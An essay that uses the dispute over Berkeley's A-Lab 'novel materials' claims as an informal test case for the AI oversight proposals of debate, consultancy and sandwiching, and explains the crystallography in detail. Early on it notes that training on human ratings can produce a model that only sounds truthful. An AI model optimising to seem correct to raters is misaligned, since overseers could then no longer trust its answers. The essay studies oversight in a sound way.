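# The AI materials-discovery disputes as informal tests of debate and sandwiching

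## The oversight problem, debate, sandwiching and the chemistry in dispute

People regularly have to accept or reject expert work that they cannot check. A journal editor deciding whether to publish a chemistry paper doesn't repeat the experiments, and often lacks the training to do so. Referees know more, but they also depend on the authors' data. Journalists and readers mostly take the result on trust. Since 2023, disputes in materials science have strained this trust. Several research groups announced that AI had discovered new materials, and outside chemists replied that many of the discoveries were mistaken. The earliest of these disputes concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley.

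AI safety researchers study the same difficulty because they expect AI systems to produce work that no supervisor can fully check unaided. They call supervising such systems scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In one common way of training language models, people rate a model's answers, and the training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training will produce a model that merely sounds truthful.

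Debate is a proposed method of oversight, and sandwiching is a proposed experimental design for testing whether an oversight method works. The materials disputes have many of the same parts as both, though nobody planned the disputes as a trial of either.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum and each agent tries only to win, so neither has a reason to let the other's weak claim pass.

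Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope the game has honest equilibria. In such an equilibrium, both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they can while searching for whatever the other has missed, and neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

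Irving and colleagues first illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The complete case for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one path through it, on the theory that two strong opponents will have chosen the path that matters. An agent that switches to Hawaii halfway through has admitted defeat. They acknowledge that this rule is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they argue. The rule is also awkward in science, where a researcher who concedes an error and corrects the paper has behaved well.

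Their example of counting primes shows the narrowing most clearly. Alice states how many primes lie below some very large number. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test them all, so Alice must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those two counts must be false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number.

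For example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She might report four below 8, which is correct, and three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob picks the upper half. She then reports one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks 12 to 15. She reports one in the pair 12 and 13 and one in the pair 14 and 15, and Bob picks the second pair. Alice now has to call 14 or 15 prime, and if she chooses 15, the judge divides it by three. Alice could have put the error elsewhere, but one of her claims would still have been wrong. Four halvings settled a claim about 16 numbers, and twenty would settle a claim about a million.

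Irving and colleagues describe the power of this procedure using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H, whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the length of the question q. Working alone, H can settle the problems in the class P. If one prover may give H a proposed solution x to check, H can settle the larger class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found, like a completed sudoku. With an opponent present, the question is whether Alice has some x that H will accept whatever y Bob replies, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Every extra round adds another "there is" or "for all" to the front of the formula. When the number of rounds may also grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer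 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One of these is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, where a novice who cannot judge a master's move can still count the score after two masters have played the game out.

These are "analogies only", as Irving and colleagues put it. The theorem assumes a judge who never errs at small steps, and debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the assumption about computing power, showing that the debater for the correct answer keeps the larger expected payoff even when it can use only strategies that it can compute in limited time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as zooming in on an easily verifiable claim. Disputes over crystals do not start out as two-player zero-sum games, and the paper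 acknowledges that few problems do.

When the material is too large for the judge to read, the debaters reveal small parts of it, and debate works only if they cannot fake those parts. Irving and colleagues give the example that debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. Some questions about crystals have the same problem.

### Consultancy and sandwiching

To test whether an opponent helps the judge, experimenters need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues call theirs consultancy. The judge talks to a single expert, whom the experimenters randomly assign to defend the right answer half of the time and a wrong one otherwise. The expert may write twice as much per turn as a debater, which keeps the amount of argument per round equal. The set-up represents a worst case of training by human ratings, in which one knowledgeable party tries to convince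 the judge of a falsehood and nobody contradicts it. Judges did about ten percentage points better with debate than with consultancy, both in Michael and colleagues' experiment and in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025).

The reader of a newly published discovery is somewhat like the judge in consultancy, having heard only from the claimant. The comparison is loose because claimants generally believe what they publish, whereas a consultant is assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

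If nobody can check a piece of work, nobody can check whether a method for overseeing it succeeded. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested practising on work that somebody can check. The experimenter "sandwiches" a model between people less capable than it at some task and people more capable, then looks for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot program try to get a model to write short functions as well as it would after training by expert software engineers. In another, people who know only one of two languages oversee translation between the two with at most a dictionary.

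Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into a protocol. The non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs the task well. They may use no help from the experts, including anything the experts wrote beforehand. The experts then grade the result. If they helped earlier, the experiment would no longer show how oversight would go where no experts exist. In the discussion under the original post, Cotra endorsed a reader's demand that experts stay completely out of the training. In their first trial, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design and replaced the expert graders with test questions that had known answers, which were not available in the materials disputes.

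Bowman and colleagues list debate among the techniques that a sandwiching experiment could test. Michael and colleagues describe their debate study as a variant of sandwiching in which human debaters stand in for future AI systems.

One commenter on Cotra's post objected that there is already an enormous amount of evidence on this problem. A business owner who knows what a contract should achieve, but knows no law, has to rely on a lawyer who knows the law but not the business. People have faced such problems for centuries and, in the commenter's opinion, have found no good solution in practice. The objection is fair, and it is also a reason to study real cases closely. Most of them never get a reliable assessment, but in the materials disputes experts later rechecked the results and published their findings.

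### Ordered and disordered crystals

The atoms in a crystal repeat in a regular pattern, and each position in the repeating unit is called a site. Common salt, sodium chloride, has sites for sodium and sites for chlorine. Potassium chloride has the same arrangement, with potassium in place of sodium. The two can also form mixed crystals with the formula Na₁₋ₓKₓCl, where x is between 0 and 1. The A-Lab's principal critics, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), use this example in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. Sodium and potassium occupy the metal sites at random, and x is the probability that a given metal site holds potassium. A family of crystals whose composition varies continuously between two compounds is called a solid solution, and the random sharing of sites is called site disorder.

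The same elements may instead be ordered, with each occupying its own positions. Ordering often enlarges the repeating unit or lowers its symmetry, and it can change how the material behaves. In spinels, a common family of oxides, the degree of mixing between metals affects magnetism and electrical transport. Leeman and colleagues therefore reject the argument that an ordered compound and its disordered version are the same material.

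Databases classify crystals by site occupancy, counting a crystal as disordered if any site in its recorded structure is only partly filled by a given element. Antypov, Collins and colleagues (2025) apply this rule in *Classification and statistical analysis of structural disorder in crystalline materials*. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) is the main record of experimentally reported inorganic crystals. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) found disorder in 102,637 of its 219,719 structures, or 47%. In 73% of the disordered structures, different elements share a site, while the rest have atoms spread over alternative positions or sites that are partly empty. Similar elements mix most readily, and disorder becomes more common as the number of elements in a compound grows.

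The phrase "new material" is therefore ambiguous. Leeman and colleagues concede that whether a solid solution with x = 0.1 is a different material from one with x = 0.2 depends on the context and the field. They ask anyone claiming a new material to state how it differs from the known ones. Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age*, separate novelty of composition from novelty of structure, and treat a computer's prediction as a candidate that becomes a discovery only when somebody makes the material.

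Even looking up whether a compound is known takes skill. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so. They had screened out reported compounds, mainly using the databases' own records, but later found that other chemists had already reported three of the products. One of the three was already in the ICSD, although the Materials Project, a large public database of computed crystals, labelled it "theoretical".

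### What a diffraction pattern can settle

Most of the evidence in the disputes comes from powder X-ray diffraction (XRD). A chemist directs X-rays at a powder and records how strongly they scatter at each angle. Rays scattered by the regular layers of atoms in a crystal reinforce one another only at certain angles, which produces sharp peaks. The peaks' positions depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. A mixture produces the peaks of all its ingredients, laid over one another.

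Ordering sometimes leaves a clear trace, because the larger repeating unit can add peaks that a disordered crystal lacks. One of Di Gianluca and colleagues' targets was Hf₂MoIr, a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium. If molybdenum and iridium had occupied their predicted separate positions, the pattern would have had a peak at 23.6 degrees, but there was no peak there. This resembles the last step in the prime-counting debate, because a claim about an entire crystal now depends on whether there is a peak at one place on a chart. An editor with no knowledge of crystallography could follow it, but would still have to trust somebody about where the peak should have been.

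Two other targets, both compounds of aluminium, iron and cobalt, had no such peak to look for. It was unclear whether the iron and cobalt had ordered. X-rays scatter from electrons, and they barely distinguish iron from cobalt because an iron atom has 26 electrons and a cobalt atom has 27. Di Gianluca and colleagues calculated that the extra lines from ordering would have at most 0.04% of the strongest line's intensity. Ordered and disordered models fitted the data equally well. The team listed both samples as disordered but noted that either could equally be the predicted ordered compound. More argument over the same X-ray pattern cannot settle the question. That would take a different measurement, such as neutron diffraction, which can separate some metals that X-rays barely distinguish.

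Chemists extract a structure from a powder pattern by Rietveld refinement. They propose one or more crystal structures, compute the whole pattern that these should produce, and let software adjust the details (the size of the repeating unit, the atomic positions, the share of each ingredient) until the computed curve lies as close as possible to the measured one. A standard measure of the remaining misfit is

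R_wp = √[ Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ² ],

where yᵢ is the measured intensity at the i-th angle, cᵢ the computed intensity, and wᵢ a weight that gives precise readings more influence.

Leeman and colleagues warn against relying on a single score, which is attractive to a judge who cannot read the curve. They argue that no value of R_wp is enough to show that a model is even approximately correct. A slightly wrong peak shape and a missed peak may worsen the score by the same amount, although the missed peak could mean that the whole structure is wrong. The absence of one small ordering peak barely changes the score but can refute a claim of order. Models with lower symmetry also have more adjustable parameters, so some improvement in their fit is expected even if they are no more accurate.

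Testing only the structure one hopes to find can also mislead, because the powder may instead contain a known compound, a known solid solution or leftover ingredients. Leeman and colleagues recommend trying all the plausible known candidates and accepting a new compound only if it explains the pattern better than they do. This puts the burden of proof on the claimant. A critic who shows that a known disordered compound fits equally well has removed the evidence for a discovery, but has not proved that the ordered compound is absent. Much of the argument in the disputes is about what to conclude when both fit equally well.

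### Why the predictions are ordered

The A-Lab's compounds were first predicted using density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method for computing the energy of a given arrangement of atoms. Databases hold these energies for very large numbers of real and hypothetical crystals. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. On a plot of energy against composition, the stable compounds form a lower boundary called the convex hull, so a predicted compound "on the hull" is one calculated to be stable.

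The calculation requires a specific atom on each site, so it cannot directly represent a site listed as half sodium and half potassium. According to *Virp* (2026), this limitation is why the Materials Project and a similar collection, the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD), lack site-disordered materials. Faster machine-learned substitutes for DFT have the same limitation, according to *Agentic Global Optimization of Site-Disordered Crystalline Materials* (2026). Some methods replace the mixture with an imaginary average atom, which loses the particular interactions between neighbouring atoms. Others compute many explicit arrangements, but the number of arrangements grows quickly. Sixteen sites shared equally by two elements allow 12,870 arrangements before symmetry removes the duplicates. Jakob and colleagues consider such calculations unfeasible for large searches. A May 2026 review,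 *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), found that large-scale screening and generative AI still worked mainly with ordered structures.

The standard calculated energies refer to absolute zero, but chemists make these materials at high temperatures, which favour mixing. When two elements share sites equally and at random, the mixing lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per shared site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). Molybdenum and iridium fill half the sites in Hf₂MoIr, so the reduction is about 38 meV per atom, whereas OQMD places the ordered compound only 12 meV per atom below its competitors. This comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because the mixing effect competes with the energy difference between the ordered and disordered arrangements, which the 12 meV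 does not measure. Di Gianluca and colleagues held their sample at 1,000 °C for a week, and the predicted molybdenum–iridium order did not appear. They leave open whether the disordered crystal is the stable one at that temperature or the atoms needed more time to order.

Of their 34 targets, eight formed either the predicted structure or another ordered structure at the same composition, and ten formed what the team classed as disordered relatives of the prediction. Carefully chosen predictions have a much better record. All eight successes were among the 11 targets that had a low estimated chance of disorder, lay below the OQMD hull and passed a test of mechanical stability. Di Gianluca and colleagues also cite an earlier search within a single well-understood chemical family, in which 15 of 16 attempted compounds formed as predicted. So a prediction of order may well be right, but it needs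 evidence from the powder because the calculation assumed order.

### The parts matched

The table sets the parts of the two proposals beside the people and documents in the materials disputes.

| In the oversight proposals | In the materials disputes |
|---|---|
| Two opposed debaters | The claimant, who reports a discovery, and the critic, who disputes it |
| Alternating statements | Papers, critiques, replies and corrections |
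| Evidence that the debaters reveal | Diffraction patterns, structure files and refinements |
| The judge | Referees, editors, journalists and readers |
| The model under oversight (sandwiching) | The AI system that predicted the materials or analysed the powders |
| Ground truth, or the experts' final grade | Later re-analysis by chemists |

The cases will test this analogy, which looks weakest in the bottom row. Michael and colleagues scored their judges against answers that neither debater controlled, whereas the re-analysis of a disputed material often comes from the critics, who are one side of the debate. Timing also weakens the analogy, because referees normally give their verdict before publication, when no outside critic has seen the work. Unless referees raise the objections themselves, they are closer to the judge in consultancy than to the judge of a debate.

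## What the A-Lab paper claimed and what its referees saw

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Nature published the paper on 29 November 2023. Fourteen of its sixteen authors worked in Berkeley and the other two at Google DeepMind.

The text now online differs from the one Nature accepted in 2023. The authors corrected it in January 2026 and took "novel" out of the title, which became *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The one-sentence summary on the PubMed Central copy still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

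### From a list of targets to a powder

Szymanski and colleagues started from Materials Project entries marked "theoretical", meaning that the ICSD held no matching record. They kept those calculated to lie on the convex hull or within 10 meV per atom of it, and dropped compounds that had fewer than three elements or contained radioactive, toxic or very rare elements. To exclude known materials, they removed every composition that appeared in a handbook of inorganic substances or in a collection of syntheses that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. They acknowledged that these checks were not exhaustive. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 should be stable in air, and the team chose 58 whose ingredients were easy to get.

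For each target, a model trained on published syntheses proposes up to five recipes, much as a chemist would start from how others made something similar. In the paper's supplement, which they have also revised, Szymanski and colleagues work through MgNi(PO₃)₄, a phosphate of magnesium and nickel. The first recipe uses the most common source of each element: magnesium oxide, nickel oxide and an ammonium phosphate. For the second, the model finds a similar known compound, a barium magnesium phosphate, and uses its ingredients, replacing barium carbonate with nickel oxide. Another model predicts a temperature for each recipe. The A-Lab uses the average, here 900 °C, so that the samples can share a furnace.

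Robots do most of the physical work. One station weighs the powders, mixes them with ethanol and small ceramic balls for nine minutes, and dries the slurry in a crucible. A robot arm loads the crucibles into one of four furnaces, which holds them at the chosen temperature for four hours. Another arm takes the cooled samples to a third station, which grinds them and records a diffraction pattern in eight minutes. People still load the powders and clean the sample holders.

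### How the A-Lab identified its products

Software then has to identify what the powder contains. For each target, Szymanski and colleagues trained a separate neural network on simulated diffraction patterns. Its candidates were the target and the ICSD structures made of the target's elements. The team simulated 200 patterns for each candidate, varying them to imitate defects in real samples, such as strain, impurities and poor crystallinity.

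The team had no experimental pattern for the target, so it derived one from the target's computed structure. DFT tends to overestimate the volume of the repeating unit, by 4.3% on average, which is enough to shift the pattern's peaks. The team trained further models to correct the volume, and these cut the average error on test structures from 4.0% to 1.8%.

To identify a powder, the software runs the network 100 times, each time with a random half of the connections in some layers switched off. It takes the most frequent answer and uses the share of runs that agree as the confidence score. So the A-Lab did consider known compounds as well as the structure it hoped to find. But the network could name only the phases (the distinct crystalline ingredients of a powder) on its list, so it would have misidentified or missed any known material that wasn't there.

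A second program then runs a Rietveld refinement, starting from the phases the network picked. During training, it was rewarded for lowering R_wp, the misfit score, and penalized for crashing the refinement software or taking too many steps without improvement. According to the revised supplement, the team trained it on eight patterns from separately made samples of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃. They tested it on three mixtures of two known compounds, and it recovered the correct proportions, 56% and 44%. This is a reasonable test of whether the program can measure the proportions of known compounds, but it doesn't test whether the program can tell a new compound from an old one.

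Szymanski and colleagues describe the refinement as confirming the network's identification, but the confirmation was weak. In debate, the second party is rewarded for exposing the first party's mistakes. The refinement program fitted the phases it received as closely as it could, and was not rewarded for finding that they were the wrong phases.

The refinement also gives each phase's share of the powder by weight, and a recipe counted as a success if the target's share was more than 50%. If none of the first recipes reached that mark, an algorithm called ARROWS³ used the results so far to suggest others.

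The supplement describes one such search, for CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first four recipes gave glassy samples at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C all four produced a calcium phosphate and an iron phosphate, and turning those two into the target would release only 8 meV per atom, too little to drive the reaction well. ARROWS³ therefore proposed combinations of ingredients that had not yet been observed to react this way. One of them formed a different intermediate, with 77 meV per atom still to release, and the A-Lab stopped after this recipe yielded a powder that was 75% target at 1,000 °C.

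Each step of this search relies on the diffraction analysis to determine which reactions have taken place. A misidentified powder would corrupt the choice of later recipes as well as the final count.

### The claim as first published

The A-Lab tried 355 recipes, of which 37% produced their target. These successful recipes made 41 of the 58 targets, or 71%. Recipes from the literature-trained models produced 35 of the 41, and ARROWS³ found recipes for the other six.

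Szymanski and colleagues blamed 11 of the 17 failures on slow reactions and retried those by hand. They heated six to higher temperatures and reground and reheated the other five. One target from each group then formed, which raised the total to 43 of 58, or 74%. The paper also includes a figure of 78% (43 of 55), which excludes three failed targets whose stability calculations looked faulty. Leeman and colleagues later gave 78% as the success rate with human help, but that rate was 74%.

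The original paper is less clear about what "novel" means than about its numbers. It makes two statements about novelty. All 58 targets were "new to the lab", meaning that they were absent from the data used to train the recipe models. To the best of the authors' knowledge, 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports. They had found reports of the other six after drawing up the list.

The abstract nevertheless gave the result as "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets". All 41 could have been new to science if the six previously reported compounds were all among the failures, but at most 35 were new if all six were among the successes. The main text does not show how many of the six succeeded, and a reader can notice this gap without knowing any chemistry.

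In their *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues wrote that they had used "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The original paper's phrase "new to the lab" supports this reading. Other parts of the paper fit it badly, since searching a handbook of known substances would have been pointless if the aim was only to find out what a training set lacked.

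Szymanski's talk *The A-Lab* (2 November 2023) also points towards the stronger meaning. Szymanski presented the problem as "synthesizing novel inorganic materials" and compared the Materials Project's 146,000 compounds with the roughly 50,000 ICSD entries whose structures matched them, concluding that many hypothetical structures "have yet to be synthesized". That inference is weaker than it looks, because a computed ordered crystal may fail to match an ICSD record simply because the experimental version is disordered.

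### What the paper put before its referees

Nature received the manuscript on 16 May 2023 and accepted it on 10 October, 147 days later. It thanked "the anonymous reviewers" and published their reports in a peer review file. Attempts to retrieve that file failed, so the number of referees, their expertise, their questions and the authors' answers are unknown here. The published paper gives a good idea of the evidence the referees had, although it may differ from the manuscript they first received.

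The paper did address disorder near the end of the methods. When the automated refinement fitted a pattern badly, someone analysed it by hand. If the team suspected disorder, they fitted a version of the target in which similar metals shared sites. They still counted the result as a success if the disordered version kept the target's crystal structure and overall composition. The paper does not give the number of successes that qualified this way.

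This rule is reasonable if the question is whether a robot can make a powder with a predicted composition. A disordered product may be the closest physically possible match to a predicted ordered structure.

The rule causes a problem for the novelty test. Szymanski and colleagues had checked whether anyone had reported the *target*, but if the product was disordered, they also needed to check whether anyone had reported the disordered material, possibly at a slightly different composition. A search for an exact composition can miss a known solid solution. The Materials Project's "theoretical" label can't identify one either, because the database contains no site-disordered compounds. A disordered A-Lab product could therefore count as a success under the rule, and as novel because the ordered version was missing from the records.

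Anyone could have spotted that possibility by comparing two paragraphs of the methods, but checking whether it had happened for each compound would have taken a solid-state chemist.

The 50% threshold has a similar weakness. It works well for steering a search, where the algorithm mainly needs a signal of whether it is approaching the target. It is much weaker evidence for a new compound, since almost half of the powder may be something else, with peaks that overlap the target's. Chemists usually want a nearly pure sample before they claim a new material, partly because measuring the elements in a mixture gives only an average over all its ingredients, as Leeman and colleagues explain. They add that several chemical societies require composition measurements for newly reported materials. The A-Lab article describes no such measurement for its successful products and relies on diffraction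 to identify them.

The A-Lab paper's published supplement included the refined diffraction pattern and structure file for every reported success, and most of the code was public. If the referees had the same files, they could have refitted the patterns themselves.

Refitting all 41 would have been a lot of work, but a sample might have been enough. Suppose an expert picks five of the 41 at random and can recognise every misidentification. If four of the 41 are wrong, the probability of catching at least one is

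1 − C(37, 5)/C(41, 5) ≈ 0.42,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items from n. If 27 are wrong, the probability is above 0.99. Spot checks are therefore poor at finding isolated errors and very good at finding a systematic one. Leeman and colleagues later argued that the A-Lab's errors were systematic. If they are right, a single competent afternoon with a handful of the patterns would probably have raised the alarm before publication.

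### How close this came to consultancy

The A-Lab paper's referees resembled the judge in consultancy in that only the team making the claim had a duty to argue before them. Nobody had the job of arguing that the compounds were already known, or that the software had misidentified the powders.

But referees have powers that a judge in consultancy lacks. They can demand another measurement, search the literature or refit the data themselves, and recommend rejection until the authors satisfy them. Editors also choose referees for their knowledge of the subject, so the editor is a better match for the weaker judge, and a referee who objects is something like the opposing debater. The exchange can be substantial. The *Peer Review File* for MatterGen, a generative model for designing crystals, contains the referees' reports on each version of the paper, followed by the authors' rebuttals.

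An editor therefore gets a debate only if some referee sees the problem. The A-Lab paper combined robotics, language models, active learning, quantum calculations and crystallography, and few people could check all of it. An editor can find referees who are excellent on most of these subjects and still have nobody who would question a Rietveld fit. The editor is then arguably worse off than a judge in consultancy, because the referees' approval seems to cover a point that none of them examined.

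Referees also have less incentive than debaters to catch false claims, because a debater who lets one pass loses the game, while an anonymous referee usually loses nothing. The A-Lab team probably believed what it wrote, and its referees had no known error rate to go by, though a judge in consultancy may have one. So the advantage of debate over consultancy that Michael and colleagues measured may not carry over to peer review.

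The judge in these experiments also answers one question at a time, whereas Nature's acceptance covered four claims at once, namely that the robots worked, that the recipes were sensible, that the software had identified the products, and that those products were new. A referee could have found the first two impressive enough to justify publication. Even Leeman and colleagues, who reject the discoveries, praise the robotics and the recipe prediction. We can therefore learn little from the acceptance about how anyone judged the diffraction evidence. Before the 2026 correction, however, Nature had reviewers assess the re-analysed diffraction data specifically.

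## The critique of the A-Lab paper, the authors' replies and the 2026 correction

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, became the A-Lab paper's opposing debater when he posted objections on X within days of its publication in Nature on 29 November 2023. The argument ran for more than two years, through a reply on LinkedIn, a preprint, a journal article and a formal correction. Both sides often treated three questions as one: whether the A-Lab made the compounds it set out to make, whether the atoms in them were ordered as predicted, and whether the compounds were new to science.

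### The first exchange

The public claim was bolder than the detailed description of the methods. In its launch-day announcement, Berkeley Lab (2023) credited the A-Lab with 41 new compounds, or more than two a day, and added that a human researcher can need months of guesswork to create one.

Palgrave repeated his objections in a letter to Nature and in an interview with VentureBeat. Most concerned the computed curves that the A-Lab team had laid over its measured diffraction patterns. He said that in some cases the models were "completely different to the data". He also argued that some of the materials were already known, and concluded that the paper's central claim could not stand. Readers who don't know crystallography can check part of his critique by looking for tall measured peaks with no computed peak beneath them, but they can't easily tell how much such a mismatch matters.

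Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he argued confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples", but the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He therefore conceded much of the criticism about the quality of the fits without withdrawing any claim about the compounds. This distinction is reasonable up to a point, because a crude fit can still identify the main ingredient of a powder, but Palgrave's complaint was that some of the fits were too poor to identify anything.

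VentureBeat heard from both Palgrave and Ceder and concluded that AI was a promising tool that still needed human experts. Both men could have agreed with that conclusion, which did not settle whether the 41 compounds were new.

Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton, had meanwhile contacted Palgrave and suggested a more complete analysis. The two groups posted this analysis, the critique by Leeman and colleagues, as a preprint in January 2024, and the journal PRX Energy published it on 7 March.

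When the preprint appeared, Chemistry World asked an outside expert, Susan Latturner of Florida State University, to comment. She thought the A-Lab's approach was interesting and worthy of high-level publication, but she agreed with the critics about the products. The A-Lab had made several variants of the same compound with some elements swapped, and its software had classified each change of composition as a new material. Ceder's lab did not answer the magazine's request for comment in time, so readers could compare the critics' full analysis only with a LinkedIn post that Ceder had written before that analysis existed.

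### Four kinds of error

Leeman and colleagues reviewed all 43 compounds that the A-Lab paper reported as made, 41 by the robots and two with human help. According to them, the A-Lab team's own data showed that each of seven compounds made up less than half of its powder by weight, which made these only partial successes. They scored the remaining 36 for four types of error.

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
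|---|---|
| The computed curve fits the data so poorly that the model means nothing | 18 |
| The structure file used for the fit differs from the predicted structure | 8 |
| The prediction has ordered atoms, but nothing in the data shows order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The numbers add up to 53 because many compounds have more than one error. Only one compound, CaFe₂P₂O₉, has none.

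The A-Lab paper had disclosed the practice behind the second error. Under a rule in its methods, a disordered version of a target still counted as a success. Leeman and colleagues describe this as changing the prediction to match the observed pattern, which sounds like misconduct, but they also quote the A-Lab team's statement that it had refitted some patterns with disordered structures. Their count is useful mainly because the paper did not report how many successes depended on the rule.

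The third error is the most common and the most important. In seven of the 24 cases, the A-Lab team had also switched to a different structure file, usually one with disordered atoms. In the other 17, it had fitted the ordered structure without testing whether the known disordered compound would fit the data equally well. The stated rule doesn't justify this, because the team had applied it only where it already suspected disorder.

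For 16 of the 36 compounds, the critics' tally lists the second or third error, or both, and nothing else. In most of these cases the critics accept, or at least don't deny, that the powder contains roughly the intended elements in the intended arrangement of sites. They deny that the elements are sorted among those sites as predicted. (A few are more doubtful. For three phosphates containing calcium, Leeman and colleagues say the pattern cannot even show that calcium entered the crystal.)

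The critics conclude that the A-Lab discovered no new materials. They accepted three of the 58 targets as correctly made, a success rate of 5%, and all three had been reported in the literature by the time Nature published the A-Lab paper. That paper reported a 74% success rate for the same work. Most of the gap comes from different standards for whether a disordered version of a target compound counts as a success.

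Leeman and colleagues did not have the original measurements, so they digitised the published plots. Their software had trouble with the green dots marking the measured points, so they read off the computed curve and the difference curve and added them to recover the measurements. They also had to estimate the peak shapes because they lacked the instrument's settings. They wrote that the procedure was "certainly not ideal" and did not claim that their fits were definitive.

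This weakness matters more for some of their arguments about order, which depend on small differences in height between two peaks. Digitising a plot can easily blur those differences, but it won't hide or invent a strong peak. Leeman and colleagues also did not refit every pattern. They matched the 18 phosphates to known materials only provisionally, and argued that the A-Lab team was responsible for proving the compounds.

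### How the dispute over Mg₃NiO₄ narrowed to one peak

The critics' clearest case is Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel that was one of the dozens of new compounds the A-Lab project claimed to have made. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide are known to mix in any proportion, so a powder with this composition is new only if its magnesium and nickel are ordered. If they are ordered, the diffraction pattern must have a peak near 21.1 degrees. The critics thus narrow a large claim to one that a judge can check, as debaters do in the prime-counting game of Irving and colleagues.

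Both versions of the crystal have their atoms arranged as in common salt, with metal atoms at the corners and face centres of a cube and oxygen in between. In the predicted crystal, nickel sits at the corners and magnesium at the face centres. The cube's horizontal metal layers, half a cube apart, therefore alternate between pure magnesium and an equal mix of magnesium and nickel. In the disordered crystal, every layer has the same average mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel.

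X-rays scattered from layers a distance d apart reinforce one another at the angle given by Bragg's law,

λ = 2d sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength and θ is half the angle plotted on the chart. The cube is 4.203 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With the copper X-rays common in laboratories, λ is 1.5406 ångströms, and the law gives 2θ = 21.1 degrees. At that angle, the layers halfway between scatter exactly out of step with the rest. If all the layers are alike, the waves cancel and there is no peak. If the layers differ, the cancellation is incomplete, and what survives depends on the difference between a nickel atom, with 28 electrons, and a magnesium atom, with 12. That is a large difference, so the peak should be easy to see.

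Leeman and colleagues found no such peak in the published pattern. The structure file the A-Lab team supplied described the disordered version, although the paper's target was the ordered one.

They then used the size of the cube to work out what the powder was. In a solid solution the size usually changes in proportion to the composition, a rule known as Vegard's law. Pure magnesium oxide has a cube 4.214 ångströms wide, and pure nickel oxide one of 4.1718. The share of nickel in the sample is therefore about

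(4.214 − 4.2031) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26,

and a quarter of the metal atoms in Mg₃NiO₄ are nickel. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the powder belonged to the series of magnesium–nickel oxides that chemists have studied for many years.

A judge who knew no crystallography could follow nearly all of this and even redo the arithmetic, but it doesn't settle the whole dispute. Ceder could fairly reply that the calculation shows the powder has exactly the intended composition. The absent peak refutes the claim that the metals are ordered, and therefore the claim that the material is new, but the critics' own figures support the claim that the recipe worked. The prime-counting game avoids this problem because both players know from the start which number they disagree about.

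The disorder isn't surprising. In their supplement, Szymanski and colleagues put the energy available for forming the ordered compound from the two oxides at only 11 meV per atom. Random mixing of the metals lowers the free energy by about 31 meV per atom at 1,000 °C, minus any energy the disorder adds. Leeman and colleagues add that a different route might still produce the ordered crystal.

Mg₃NiO₄ is also an odd test of an autonomous laboratory, because it was one of the two compounds that formed only with human help. It mainly tests how the team judged its products.

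### When the pattern could not show order

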